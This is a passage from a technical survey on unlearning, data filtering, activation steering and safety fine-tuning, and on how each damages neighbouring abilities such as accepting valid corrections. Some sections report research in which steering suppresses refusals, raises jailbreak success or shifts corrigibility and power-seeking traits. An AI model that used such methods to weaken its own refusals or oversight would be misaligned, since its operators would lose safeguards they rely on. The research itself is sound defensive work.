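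This is the most direct evidence that removing knowledge does more damage to nearby knowledge when the two overlap in a network. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, which could affect the damage for other reasons, but this one kept both the same. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may alter other properties of a model. An obvious one is where the knowledge is stored. Selective Gradient Masking separates biology from other subjects, but it also concentrates biology in a few neurons and heads, and concentrated knowledge may be easier to remove without harming other knowledge, whether or not the two overlap. Six training runs that fall into two groups are also too few to show that each further increase in separation helps.

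Unlearning damaged the adjacent subjects, medicine and chemistry, more than the distant ones, because they are closer to biology and none of the methods had any adjacent text to train on. Separation still reduced the damage under weighted gradient ascent. Under RMU, the damage may have been too small to rank. The training had also separated biology from the adjacent subjects only about two-thirds as much as from the distant ones, so the adjacent subjects gained less protection.

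### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained two or more terms from a list of keywords related to hazardous biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer to a hazardous question without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

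The tests O'Brien and colleagues used could hardly have detected a loss on the migraine question, though. The main test of general knowledge left out all biology. A second one covered high-school and college biology, but they excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A keyword filter probably also removes many medical articles about toxins. For the last stage of training, they tried having a classifier check the flagged documents, which reduced the share they removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

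Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with Selective Gradient Masking on the same Wikipedia data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It ended up better at the adjacent subjects than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. However, it needed 5% to 6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same level of general knowledge.

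Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of gradient routing in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small modules to the MLP layers, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and directed most of the learning about each subject into its module. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as filtering that subject out of the training data.

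| Approach | What it removed | Largest model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology | 254 million parameters | 5–6% more computation for the same general knowledge |
| Added modules (Roland and colleagues) | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion parameters | Up to 10% more active MLP parameters |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Documents with keywords on hazardous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Under 1% of training computation, and no observed loss of unrelated abilities |

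Filtering is the simplest of these methods and works well when the labels are good. But when Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the data, filtering left the models about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%, presumably because of absorption. Developers can also suppress a subject by gradient ascent during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) reports that in larger models, starting earlier gives a better balance between lasting suppression and general performance.

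Even perfect filtering doesn't remove what a model can work out from other subjects. In one of Roland and colleagues' tests, a small model that had seen no stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. Most of what it needed was ordinary English, which it had learned from other stories. Roland and colleagues accept that cleanly separating a hazardous capability from a wanted one may be impossible with any method when the two overlap heavily.

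### How damage spreads from the forget set

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage extends. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, drew 100 small forget sets from them and unlearned each set separately in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tracked perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The table shows the results for gradient ascent in Llama-3.1-8B, along with scores on a multiple-choice quiz about the same passages.

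| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 times as high | 61.4% → 52.1% |
| Other passages on the same subject | 3.49 times as high | 57.9% → 54.3% |
| Passages on other subjects | 2.31 times as high | 59.0% → 56.2% |

The damage weakened with distance but never vanished, and the order was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent without a retain set is unusually destructive. With the two gentler methods, perplexity rose by at most 65%, even on the forget set.

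The table also suggests why broad benchmarks miss so much of the damage. On other subjects, the model became more than twice as uncertain about the text, yet its quiz score fell by less than three points. A model gets a multiple-choice question right as long as it rates the right option above the wrong ones, so it can lose a lot of confidence before its score changes.

A second reason is that test designers usually keep the forget and retain questions far apart. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, BLUR, mixes them. One of its tests replaces a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. For example, a question about abstract algebra might have "Mpro", a coronavirus protein, among its numerical options. The right answer doesn't change, so a model that had lost only its knowledge of viruses should answer just as accurately. But after RMU, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%.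 RMU scrambles the activations on text that resembles the forget set, and a single word was apparently enough to trigger this. With four other methods, accuracy changed by less than two points.

Hu and colleagues also combined a question from the forget set with a harmless one, such as a question about norovirus with one about Euler's theorem, and measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question survived. After gradient ascent on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, 23% survived when the model was given the harmless question alone and 6% when it was given both. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the original model's answers changed when it answered two questions at once, and gradient ascent had already garbled much of the model's text on harmless questions.

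Closeness doesn't affect every method in the same way. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, removed knowledge about Harry Potter and about U.S. senators from four models. Before unlearning, the models were better at recalling facts about people and places that were well connected to the central figures. This advantage was smaller after a method that trains the model to give generic answers. After gradient ascent, the pattern reversed, and the models forgot well-connected facts the most. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts depend on weights that many other facts in the forget set also use, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. If so, a benign fact that relies on the same weights would be at similar risk.

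A developer can estimate some of this damage before unlearning. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict it from the texts alone. For gradient ascent in Llama, the best of these models explained 82% of the variation in damage on subjects it had not seen in training. Measures of how the forget set relates to the test passages, such as their similarity in meaning, predicted the damage better than properties of either set alone.

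### When some loss is unavoidable

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive the exact condition under which a small unlearning step must harm the retain set. Let g_f be the gradient of the error on the forget set, and g_r the gradient of the error on the retain set. The developer wants a change in the weights, Δw, that satisfies three requirements:

- It raises the forget-set error by at least Q: g_f · Δw ≥ Q
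- It does not raise the retain-set error: g_r · Δw ≤ 0
- It is no longer than R: ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

Chen and colleagues prove that no such change exists if and only if

g_r · g_f > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

The condition is easier to read in terms of the angle θ between the two gradients. Without the second requirement, the most forgetting that a step of length R can achieve is R‖g_f‖. When θ is less than 90°, dividing both sides by ‖g_r‖‖g_f‖ and rearranging turns the condition into

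Q > R‖g_f‖ sin θ

The geometry is the same as in Young's frontier, but with weights instead of activations, so the smaller the angle, the less the model can forget without doing harm. If the two sets are identical, the angle is zero and any forgetting does harm. If the gradients are perpendicular or point in opposing directions, the condition never applies.

As expected, Chen and colleagues found that the product g_r · g_f was larger when the forget and retain sets were more alike. In an image classifier, it rose almost in step with the share of the forget set that came from the retain set's kinds of images. In Llama-2-7B, it was about 50% higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. Even then, an algorithm based on the theorem made the model forget the target while slightly improving its performance on the retain set. But the theorem covers only one small step at a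 time, and the conflict tends to grow as unlearning proceeds.

The retain gradient is an average, so it can hide losses, as averages do in Young's model. Suppose 1% of the retain set consists of medical questions about toxins, with the same gradient as the forget set, and the average gradient of the other 99% is perpendicular to that gradient and has the same length. The angle between the forget gradient and the whole retain gradient is then over 89°, so the theorem permits almost full-strength forgetting with no increase in the average retain error. But the error on the medical questions rises as much as the error on the forget set. An improvement about a hundredth that size on the rest of the retain set keeps the average flat, and a broad benchmark would show no loss.

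The natural remedy is to build the retain set from the closest benign questions. Ronchetti pairs hazardous questions with harmless ones from the same field, finds the directions that a model's activations use on the harmless ones, and allows weight changes to respond only to the remaining directions. In the edited layers, 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the variation on the harmless questions, which left most dimensions available for the edit. In Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%.

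Results in other models were weaker. In Gemma-3-4B, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second version of the method, which edits the weights in one step without training, lowered that model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. A method that removes so little can easily spare harmless knowledge. But the Qwen result is good evidence that some of the damage in other studies came from imprecise targeting rather than from overlap that the model needed.

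### How far this carries over to flattery

The geometry applies to behaviors as well as to facts. A developer could compute one gradient for yielding to pressure and another for accepting evidence, then use Chen and colleagues' condition to see how much yielding a small step can remove without weakening the model's acceptance of evidence. Overlap should therefore make removal more damaging for flattery too. The factor of four is specific to biology in small models, so it is a poor guide to how much damage removing flattery would do.

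Damage to nearby knowledge seems to follow the same pattern. Shapira and colleagues' pruning protected ordinary answers but made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. In unlearning terms, those corrections were nearby knowledge missing from the retain set. Adding them to the protected examples would be an easy first improvement.

Filtering is much less promising for flattery than for virology. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on such knowledge. A model may even need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it. Flattery looks like such a tendency, since polite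 agreement is everywhere in human writing and most of it is harmless.

Selective Gradient Masking has a different problem because it needs labels. A labeler can tell that an article about cells is about biology without seeing any context. But "You're right, it was Bruch" is a good reply to a reference note and a sycophantic one to a bare complaint, so the labeler would have to judge the whole exchange. Absorption might also remove behavior the developer wants to keep. Once the reserved part of the network had specialized in giving way, examples of justified changes of mind could start to update it too because they look similar, and deleting that part would remove both behaviors.

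The timing also differs, because these methods separate subjects during pretraining, while much of the pressure toward flattery comes later, when developers train models on human ratings. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that later training would strengthen or weaken the separation their modules provide.

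## Steering a model's activations and its side effects

Steering doesn't change a model's weights and needs only a set of contrasting examples, so a developer can try it on a finished model and switch it off if it does harm. This makes it attractive for reducing flattery and fabrication, which are hard to filter out of training data. However, a steering vector often changes other behaviors along with the intended one.

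### How to make and apply a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between a layer's average activations on texts that show a behavior and on texts that don't:

d = average activation with the behavior − average activation without it

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made vectors for 50 behaviors this way. For each behavior, they combined each of 20 questions with ten prompts, five calling for the behavior and five calling for neutral or opposite behavior, which gave 200 examples.

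A developer can then add a multiple of d to the activations h, or subtract it to suppress the behavior:

h′ = h + αd

This moves every activation by the same amount. A projection instead removes however much of the direction each activation contains. With d scaled to length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (d · h)d

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. One tracks the invention of facts, and the other tracks willingness to answer, which users want. A developer compares fabricated answers, whose activations average (6, 5), with replies that decline to answer, which average (2, 2). The difference is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. A user now asks a question that the model can answer correctly, and the activations are (0, 5). They extend 3 units along d, so the projection gives

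(0, 5) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−2.4, 3.2)

Willingness to answer has fallen by over a third, although there was no fabrication to remove.

The two features in this example are perpendicular, but the steering vector mixes them because the examples differed in both. If the developer had compared the fabricated answers with equally willing correct ones, averaging (2, 5), the difference would have been (4, 0) and the projection would have left willingness at 5. A steering vector can therefore damage a skill even when the failure and the skill use separate machinery.

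A variant called affine ablation reduces the damage and needs no new examples. It sets the component along d to its average in the replies without the behavior, 2.8 here, instead of zero. This barely changes the activations for the harmless question, which become (−0.16, 4.88).

Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts that, when steering is gentle, the intended effect grows nearly linearly with steering strength while the side effects grow quadratically. In Bas and Novak's tests, the target trait became stronger only up to a moderate steering strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

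### Side effects across nine kinds of behavior

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some use a difference of averages, and others use the direction along which the activations vary most. They steered the models to suppress refusals and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. After each intervention, they tested all five areas and four others: social behaviors (including sycophancy), reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgment.

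They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that the steering achieved, averaged over the datasets for the target behavior:

effectiveness = average of (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Entanglement measures the changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

If steering raises the target score from 60% to 70%, effectiveness is 0.25. If it also lowers one of four other scores by 20 points and leaves the other three unchanged, entanglement is 0.10. Entanglement would also be 0.10 if that score rose by 20 points, so high entanglement can reflect improvements as well as losses.

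| Aim of the steering | Success | Notable side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusals | Over half of the possible change with the two best methods, except in Gemma | More sycophancy and more attempts to prolong conversations; sometimes worse moral judgment |
| Reduce hallucination | Inconsistent | Usually small, but large swings in political views and implicit bias in Gemma and Llama |
| Reduce bias | Under 20% of the possible change | Unpredictable changes in hallucination in Gemma and Qwen |

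Steering barely affected reasoning, with average entanglement below 2% for every target. It changed social behaviors and moral and political judgment the most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political views up to 28% to the left and another's up to 25% to the right.

The weak results for hallucination may be partly due to the test. For unsupported claims, a judge compared each answer with a reference answer, so a model probably got no credit for declining to answer. Accuracy on the validation questions stayed below 20% with every method. As in the experiments on H-Neurons, steering can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

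Entanglement in this study measures side effects but doesn't show that two behaviors share machinery. The same number could come from a vector that mixes unrelated features, as in the two-number example, or from a general disturbance. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation but call it a hypothesis, since they didn't trace any of the side effects inside the models.

### Little sign of chance overlap

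In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviors in three models. They steered each model with about 50 vectors, one at a time, and had another model score the replies for every behavior on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of vector and behavior they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, which suggests that the side effects don't come simply from disturbing the model.

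General disturbance therefore explains very little of the side effects at steering strengths that leave the text fluent. The result is also evidence against purely random incidental overlap, but not against the closer packing of directions that training may produce.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Steering that made a model elaborate more also raised its initiative and the depth of its explanations, and made it less concise. In replies without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so the behaviors are fairly independent unless the model is steered. A likely reason is that many of the steering vectors share a component, since prompts that call for initiative also tend to call for fuller answers. Response length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects, so this component would have to include more than length.

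When one steering vector changes both a failure and a skill, a developer should be cautious about concluding that the two are inseparable. The link may come from how the vector was built, in which case better examples or a different method could change one without the other.

The side effects also often ran in only one direction. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Overlap between two vectors can't explain this, because the angle between them is the same whichever one a developer uses. The similarity of the vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so a small cosine between two steering vectors is poor evidence that steering will leave a skill intact. Young's geometry allows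 for this in principle, since the direction that improves a skill can differ from the direction that researchers extract by contrasting examples.

Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by learning, from unsteered text, how a change at one layer affects a later one. Using this together with probes for each behavior, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A developer could use such forecasts to choose which skills to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

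### Steering at run time and during training

In 2024, Anthropic published a case study on reducing social biases by steering features, the concept-like units that researchers extract from a model's activations. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) examined the trade-off between changing behavior and keeping accuracy with one feature-steering tool. It tested only one steering strength, so gentler steering might have reduced accuracy less.

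Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are difference vectors for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. A developer can subtract a persona vector while the model runs. The alternative is preventative steering, in which, as *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes, the developer adds the vector at every token position throughout fine-tuning and removes it for deployment.

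Adding the unwanted trait during training can, counterintuitively, leave the model with less of it. Suppose the training examples push a model's tendency to fabricate up by 5 units. If the vector already supplies 4 of them, the weights need to supply only 1. When the developer removes the vector, the model loses the other 4.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two approaches on learning new facts, a skill very close to fabrication. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. A new true fact resembles an invented one to the model because neither appeared in its earlier training data. Learning the facts might therefore make the model more likely to make things up, and hallucination did increase. They then steered just strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level.

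| Version of the model | New facts answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% | Original level |
| Fine-tuned, then steered at run time | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% | Preserved |

The model fine-tuned without steering scored 93% on the new facts. Compared with that, run-time steering lost about 60% of the correct answers, and preventative steering lost about 15%. Some of the losses may be facts that the model still stored but no longer stated, because the judge checked only whether the answer matched.

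A flat score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that the skill closest to the unwanted behavior is intact. With preventative steering, the MMLU score stayed flat even though the model lost one in seven of the new facts. MMLU tests knowledge the model had long before the fine-tuning, and its multiple-choice format doesn't let the model decline to answer. A model that has become less likely to state recently learned facts can still choose the right option on an old one.

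Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering with harmless medical data, which does not encourage the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell to nearly zero, again with little effect on MMLU. They did not test whether the less sycophantic model still accepted valid corrections, so it may have stopped deferring to users even when they were right.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked instead at refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, with and without preventative steering. As the steering got stronger, MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points, but refusals changed a great deal. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91%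 to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B.

These changes made the models safer, but they were larger than the effect on the target behavior. Hallucination expression stayed at 70% or more in all three models. The vector may carry a general tendency to comply, which would fit Gao and colleagues' account of H-Neurons. A less direct explanation is that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and preventative steering limited that damage. Tang and colleagues consider this second explanation plausible because success rates without steering were much higher after training on hallucination than on sycophancy.

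For sycophancy, the changes were smaller, and their direction varied across safety benchmarks. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while unsafe compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of this size could be noise.

In the same study, run-time steering suppressed the traits more completely, to below 6% in every model. But the researchers applied it to the original models, which showed the traits far less, so the results don't show which method works better. Steering against hallucination at full strength also reduced the coherence score of Llama's replies to 40%. The researchers did not measure MMLU scores or refusals for run-time steering.

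### Correcting the vector

Steering a model toward a trait that seems unrelated to safety can make it easier to jailbreak, meaning that a specially written prompt is more likely to get it to answer a harmful request. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports higher jailbreak success, while scores on MMLU and a trivia test usually changed by less than five points. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that removing the refusal direction from the steering vector helps only modestly, and developed a method that learns which direction to remove.

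Call the original vector v and the direction to remove r, with length 1. The corrected vector is

v* = v − (r · v)r

followed by rescaling to the length of v. The method starts with a random r and improves it step by step, using three sets of prompts. On harmful prompts, it increases the probability of words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot". On prompts that call for the intended trait, it keeps the model's output close to what the original vector produced. On harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, it limits any increase in refusals. Whenever r violates one of these two limits, the limit gets more weight in the next step.

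Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from operators), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives average jailbreak success across these three traits and seven kinds of attack. Three of the seven kinds of attack were not used to learn r. The last column compares the change in behavior under the corrected vector with the change under the original.

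| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

If the traits and the weakened refusals had depended on the same computation, no correction could have kept the traits while restoring the refusals. Most of this loss of safety was therefore avoidable. The correction also worked on a vector for shorter answers, which had raised jailbreak success by 8 points in Qwen2.5-7B even though brevity is unrelated to danger. It eliminated the increase and kept the answers just as short.

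Li and Kasneci describe r as a safety-degrading component of the original vector, but the formula can also add a component that the original vector lacked. Suppose the original vector v is (1, 0) and r lies at 80° to it, at (0.17, 0.98). The corrected vector, before rescaling, is (0.97, −0.17). It keeps nearly all of v but adds a component along the second axis, where v had none. If that axis controls refusal, the correction makes the model refuse more than it did before any steering. Both Qwen models did refuse more than they had before steering. The experiment shows that a developer can steer toward a trait without losing safety, but it doesn't establish that the method found and removed a harmful component.

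The two limits were essential. Without them, false refusals in Llama rose by 50 points on one test. Removing more directions didn't help. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one cut the intended effect by more than half. The correction also didn't restore other skills. In Llama, steering toward the three traits lowered math test scores by 5.6 to 6.8 points with the original vectors and 6.2 to 7.2 points with the corrected ones.

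The same method could protect the capability closest to an unwanted behavior. To steer against yielding, a developer could replace the harmful prompts with valid corrections, such as the reference note about Max Bruch, and look for a vector that reduces yielding without making the model ignore valid corrections. Ma and colleagues had modest success steering at right angles to the updating direction, but a vector learned this way would not depend on an accurate measurement of that direction. If the search failed for many vectors and layers, that would be some evidence that yielding and updating overlap more deeply.

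### Steering only on chosen inputs

Conditional steering uses a gate to decide when the vector acts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed it because adding a refusal vector to every prompt made a small model decline even to name two countries that use the euro. They computed a second vector, the condition vector c, by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. The rule is:

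- If the activations align with c more closely than a threshold θ, then h′ = h + αv.
- Otherwise, h′ = h.

An automatic search sets the threshold and the layer at which to check the condition, and in some layers it reverses the comparison. Developers can combine several conditions, for example to refuse requests about either hate speech or adult content.

Siu and colleagues added such a gate to all five methods in their comparison. When they suppressed refusals, the gate preserved the effect of strong steering and reduced the side effects to nearly the level of a much more cautious setting. Gated steering was also usually the most effective setting against hallucination, with only slightly more entanglement. But it did badly on bias, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set up the gate, and the gate opened when it should have stayed closed. In Llama, steering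 against answers that contradict a supplied text left the model partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgment, even with the gate.

A badly placed threshold can also harm general skills. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral text also fell on that side, so the method steered it needlessly and the model's MMLU score dropped by 16 points. The same method did little damage when steering toward compassion. *GAPS* (2026) proposes a finer gate, which steers an individual neuron only if its current activation looks more typical of the unwanted behavior than of the wanted one.

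Gates work best when the failure and the skill occur on different kinds of input. A gate that recognizes arithmetic can easily protect it from a sycophancy vector. The skill nearest to sycophancy is harder to protect because it appears in the same conversations. To treat the Canty and Bruch exchanges differently, a gate would have to detect whether an objection comes with evidence. The gate in *Room to Reconsider* had little effect for a similar reason, since it could not reliably detect when the model's first answer was right.

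## Fine-tuning and the cost to other abilities

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects the model's response to every later prompt, and a developer can't switch it off the way they can remove a steering vector.

### How one update changes other behaviors

A single output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. To raise that output on a training example with inputs x, gradient descent adds a small multiple of x to the weights. If x is (1, 1) and the multiple is 0.1, the output on x rises by 0.2. The output also rises by 0.1 on a prompt with inputs (1, 0), but stays the same on one with inputs (1, −1). The update therefore affects any prompt whose inputs to the layer have a nonzero dot product with x, whatever the prompt is about.

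A skill can get worse after safety training for at least three reasons:

- **Forgetting.** The training moved weights that the skill needs, although becoming safer didn't require moving them.
- **Shared machinery.** The failure and the skill depend on the same parts, so weakening one weakens the other.
- **A hidden skill.** The model can still do the task but has learned to refuse, or to stop thinking early.

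All three lower the test score, so the size of the loss is not enough to identify its cause. Further experiments can identify it, and the table lists their expected results.

| Experiment after safety training | Forgetting | Shared machinery | Hidden skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the first words of a helpful answer for the model | Score stays low | Score stays low | Score recovers |
| Retrain briefly on the skill | Skill returns without the failure | Skill and failure return together | Skill returns quickly |
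| Repeat the safety training with a more restricted update | Same safety, smaller loss | Smaller loss only with less safety | Depends on whether the model still learns the habit |

The retraining experiment needs a control. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions often makes it less safe, according to the studies that Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) review in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. If the failure returns after retraining on the lost skill, an experimenter should check whether it returns just as strongly after retraining on an unrelated skill.

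### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human ratings to produce InstructGPT, and found that the new model did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests. They reduced the decline by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the new training. This counteracts forgetting, so at least part of the decline was probably avoidable.

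A broader 2024 study by Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The survey reports that the best remedy they tried was model merging, which averages the weights from before and after the training. However, merging can undo some of the safety training. When *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, merging recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points the model had lost on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but lowered its score for responding safely to harmful requests from 95.5% to 73.4%.

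Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two datasets. The responses in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain include long reasoning before the answer. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and other mathematics problems (MATH500), and the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

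| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The model may still have some of the skill it appears to have lost, because every example taught it to think briefly and then refuse, and it may be doing the same on mathematics problems. Counting its refusals and measuring the length of its reasoning on those problems would help settle this.

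Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their own results is evidence against this. In another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4% while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost accuracy without becoming safer, so removing the harmful behavior can't explain the loss. In a third model, DeepSeek-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek-32B would have written itself. But harmful answers in DeepSeek-32B fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller drop than in s1.1-32B.

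Comparisons between finished models also suggest that safety and reasoning ability don't have to conflict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest all reason before answering. But these models were trained in different ways, so the ranking doesn't show how much reasoning ability each one lost in becoming safe.

### Low-rank safety training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than safety requires. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they found that the weight changes in most layers were spread over roughly 40 to 100 directions. Other researchers had found that one or a few directions control refusal.

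Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits how many directions an update can use. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of directions, and α sets the scale. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the update changes a layer's output on input x by a multiple of

b(a · x)

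The output can move only along b, by an amount set by how far x extends along a. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with rank-1 LoRA. Both methods made the models about equally safe. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming, while LoRA left it close to the original. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little accuracy on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model lost a little on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Updating only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as updating all of them.

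This is good evidence that most of the loss in reasoning came from forgetting. Both kinds of training used the same examples and made the models equally safe, so the refusals and short thinking in the data did not make the loss unavoidable. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, so models trained in the two ways may differ in how well they resist attacks.

They also explain when the method should work, using a simplified linear model. Suppose LoRA has more directions than the safety task needs, and call the excess Δ. The error on the original skill is then at most about

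C × Δ / (intrinsic dimension of the skill)

where C is the error of a model that has lost the skill completely. The intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the skill is spread over. With three excess directions, a skill with an intrinsic dimension of 118.5 loses at most about 2.5% of C, and one with a dimension of 15.5 may lose 19%. At a dimension of 1.2, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

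The theorem assumes that the safety task and the skill use perpendicular sets of input directions. It therefore explains how a careless update can damage a skill that has little to do with safety, but it doesn't cover cases where the failure and the skill share machinery.

LoRA also failed in some experiments. It gave no useful trade-off in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that this is because following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, but the model was also much smaller than the others. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* found losses in a larger instruction-following model, Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning on safe answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its IFEval score fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with ordinary updates and to 16.8% with LoRA.

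That LoRA-trained Llama also scored 10.3% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. A model that had only forgotten its science should still score about 25% by guessing. The Llama was probably refusing, or answering in a form that the test couldn't score, so its score may greatly overstate how much knowledge it lost.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Gradient projection restricts an update according to what the developer wants to protect. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this as follows:

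1. Choose a small reference dataset for each ability to protect, such as 100 to 200 examples of helpful answers and as many of truthful ones.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's error on each reference dataset.
3. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, dropping any that are nearly redundant.
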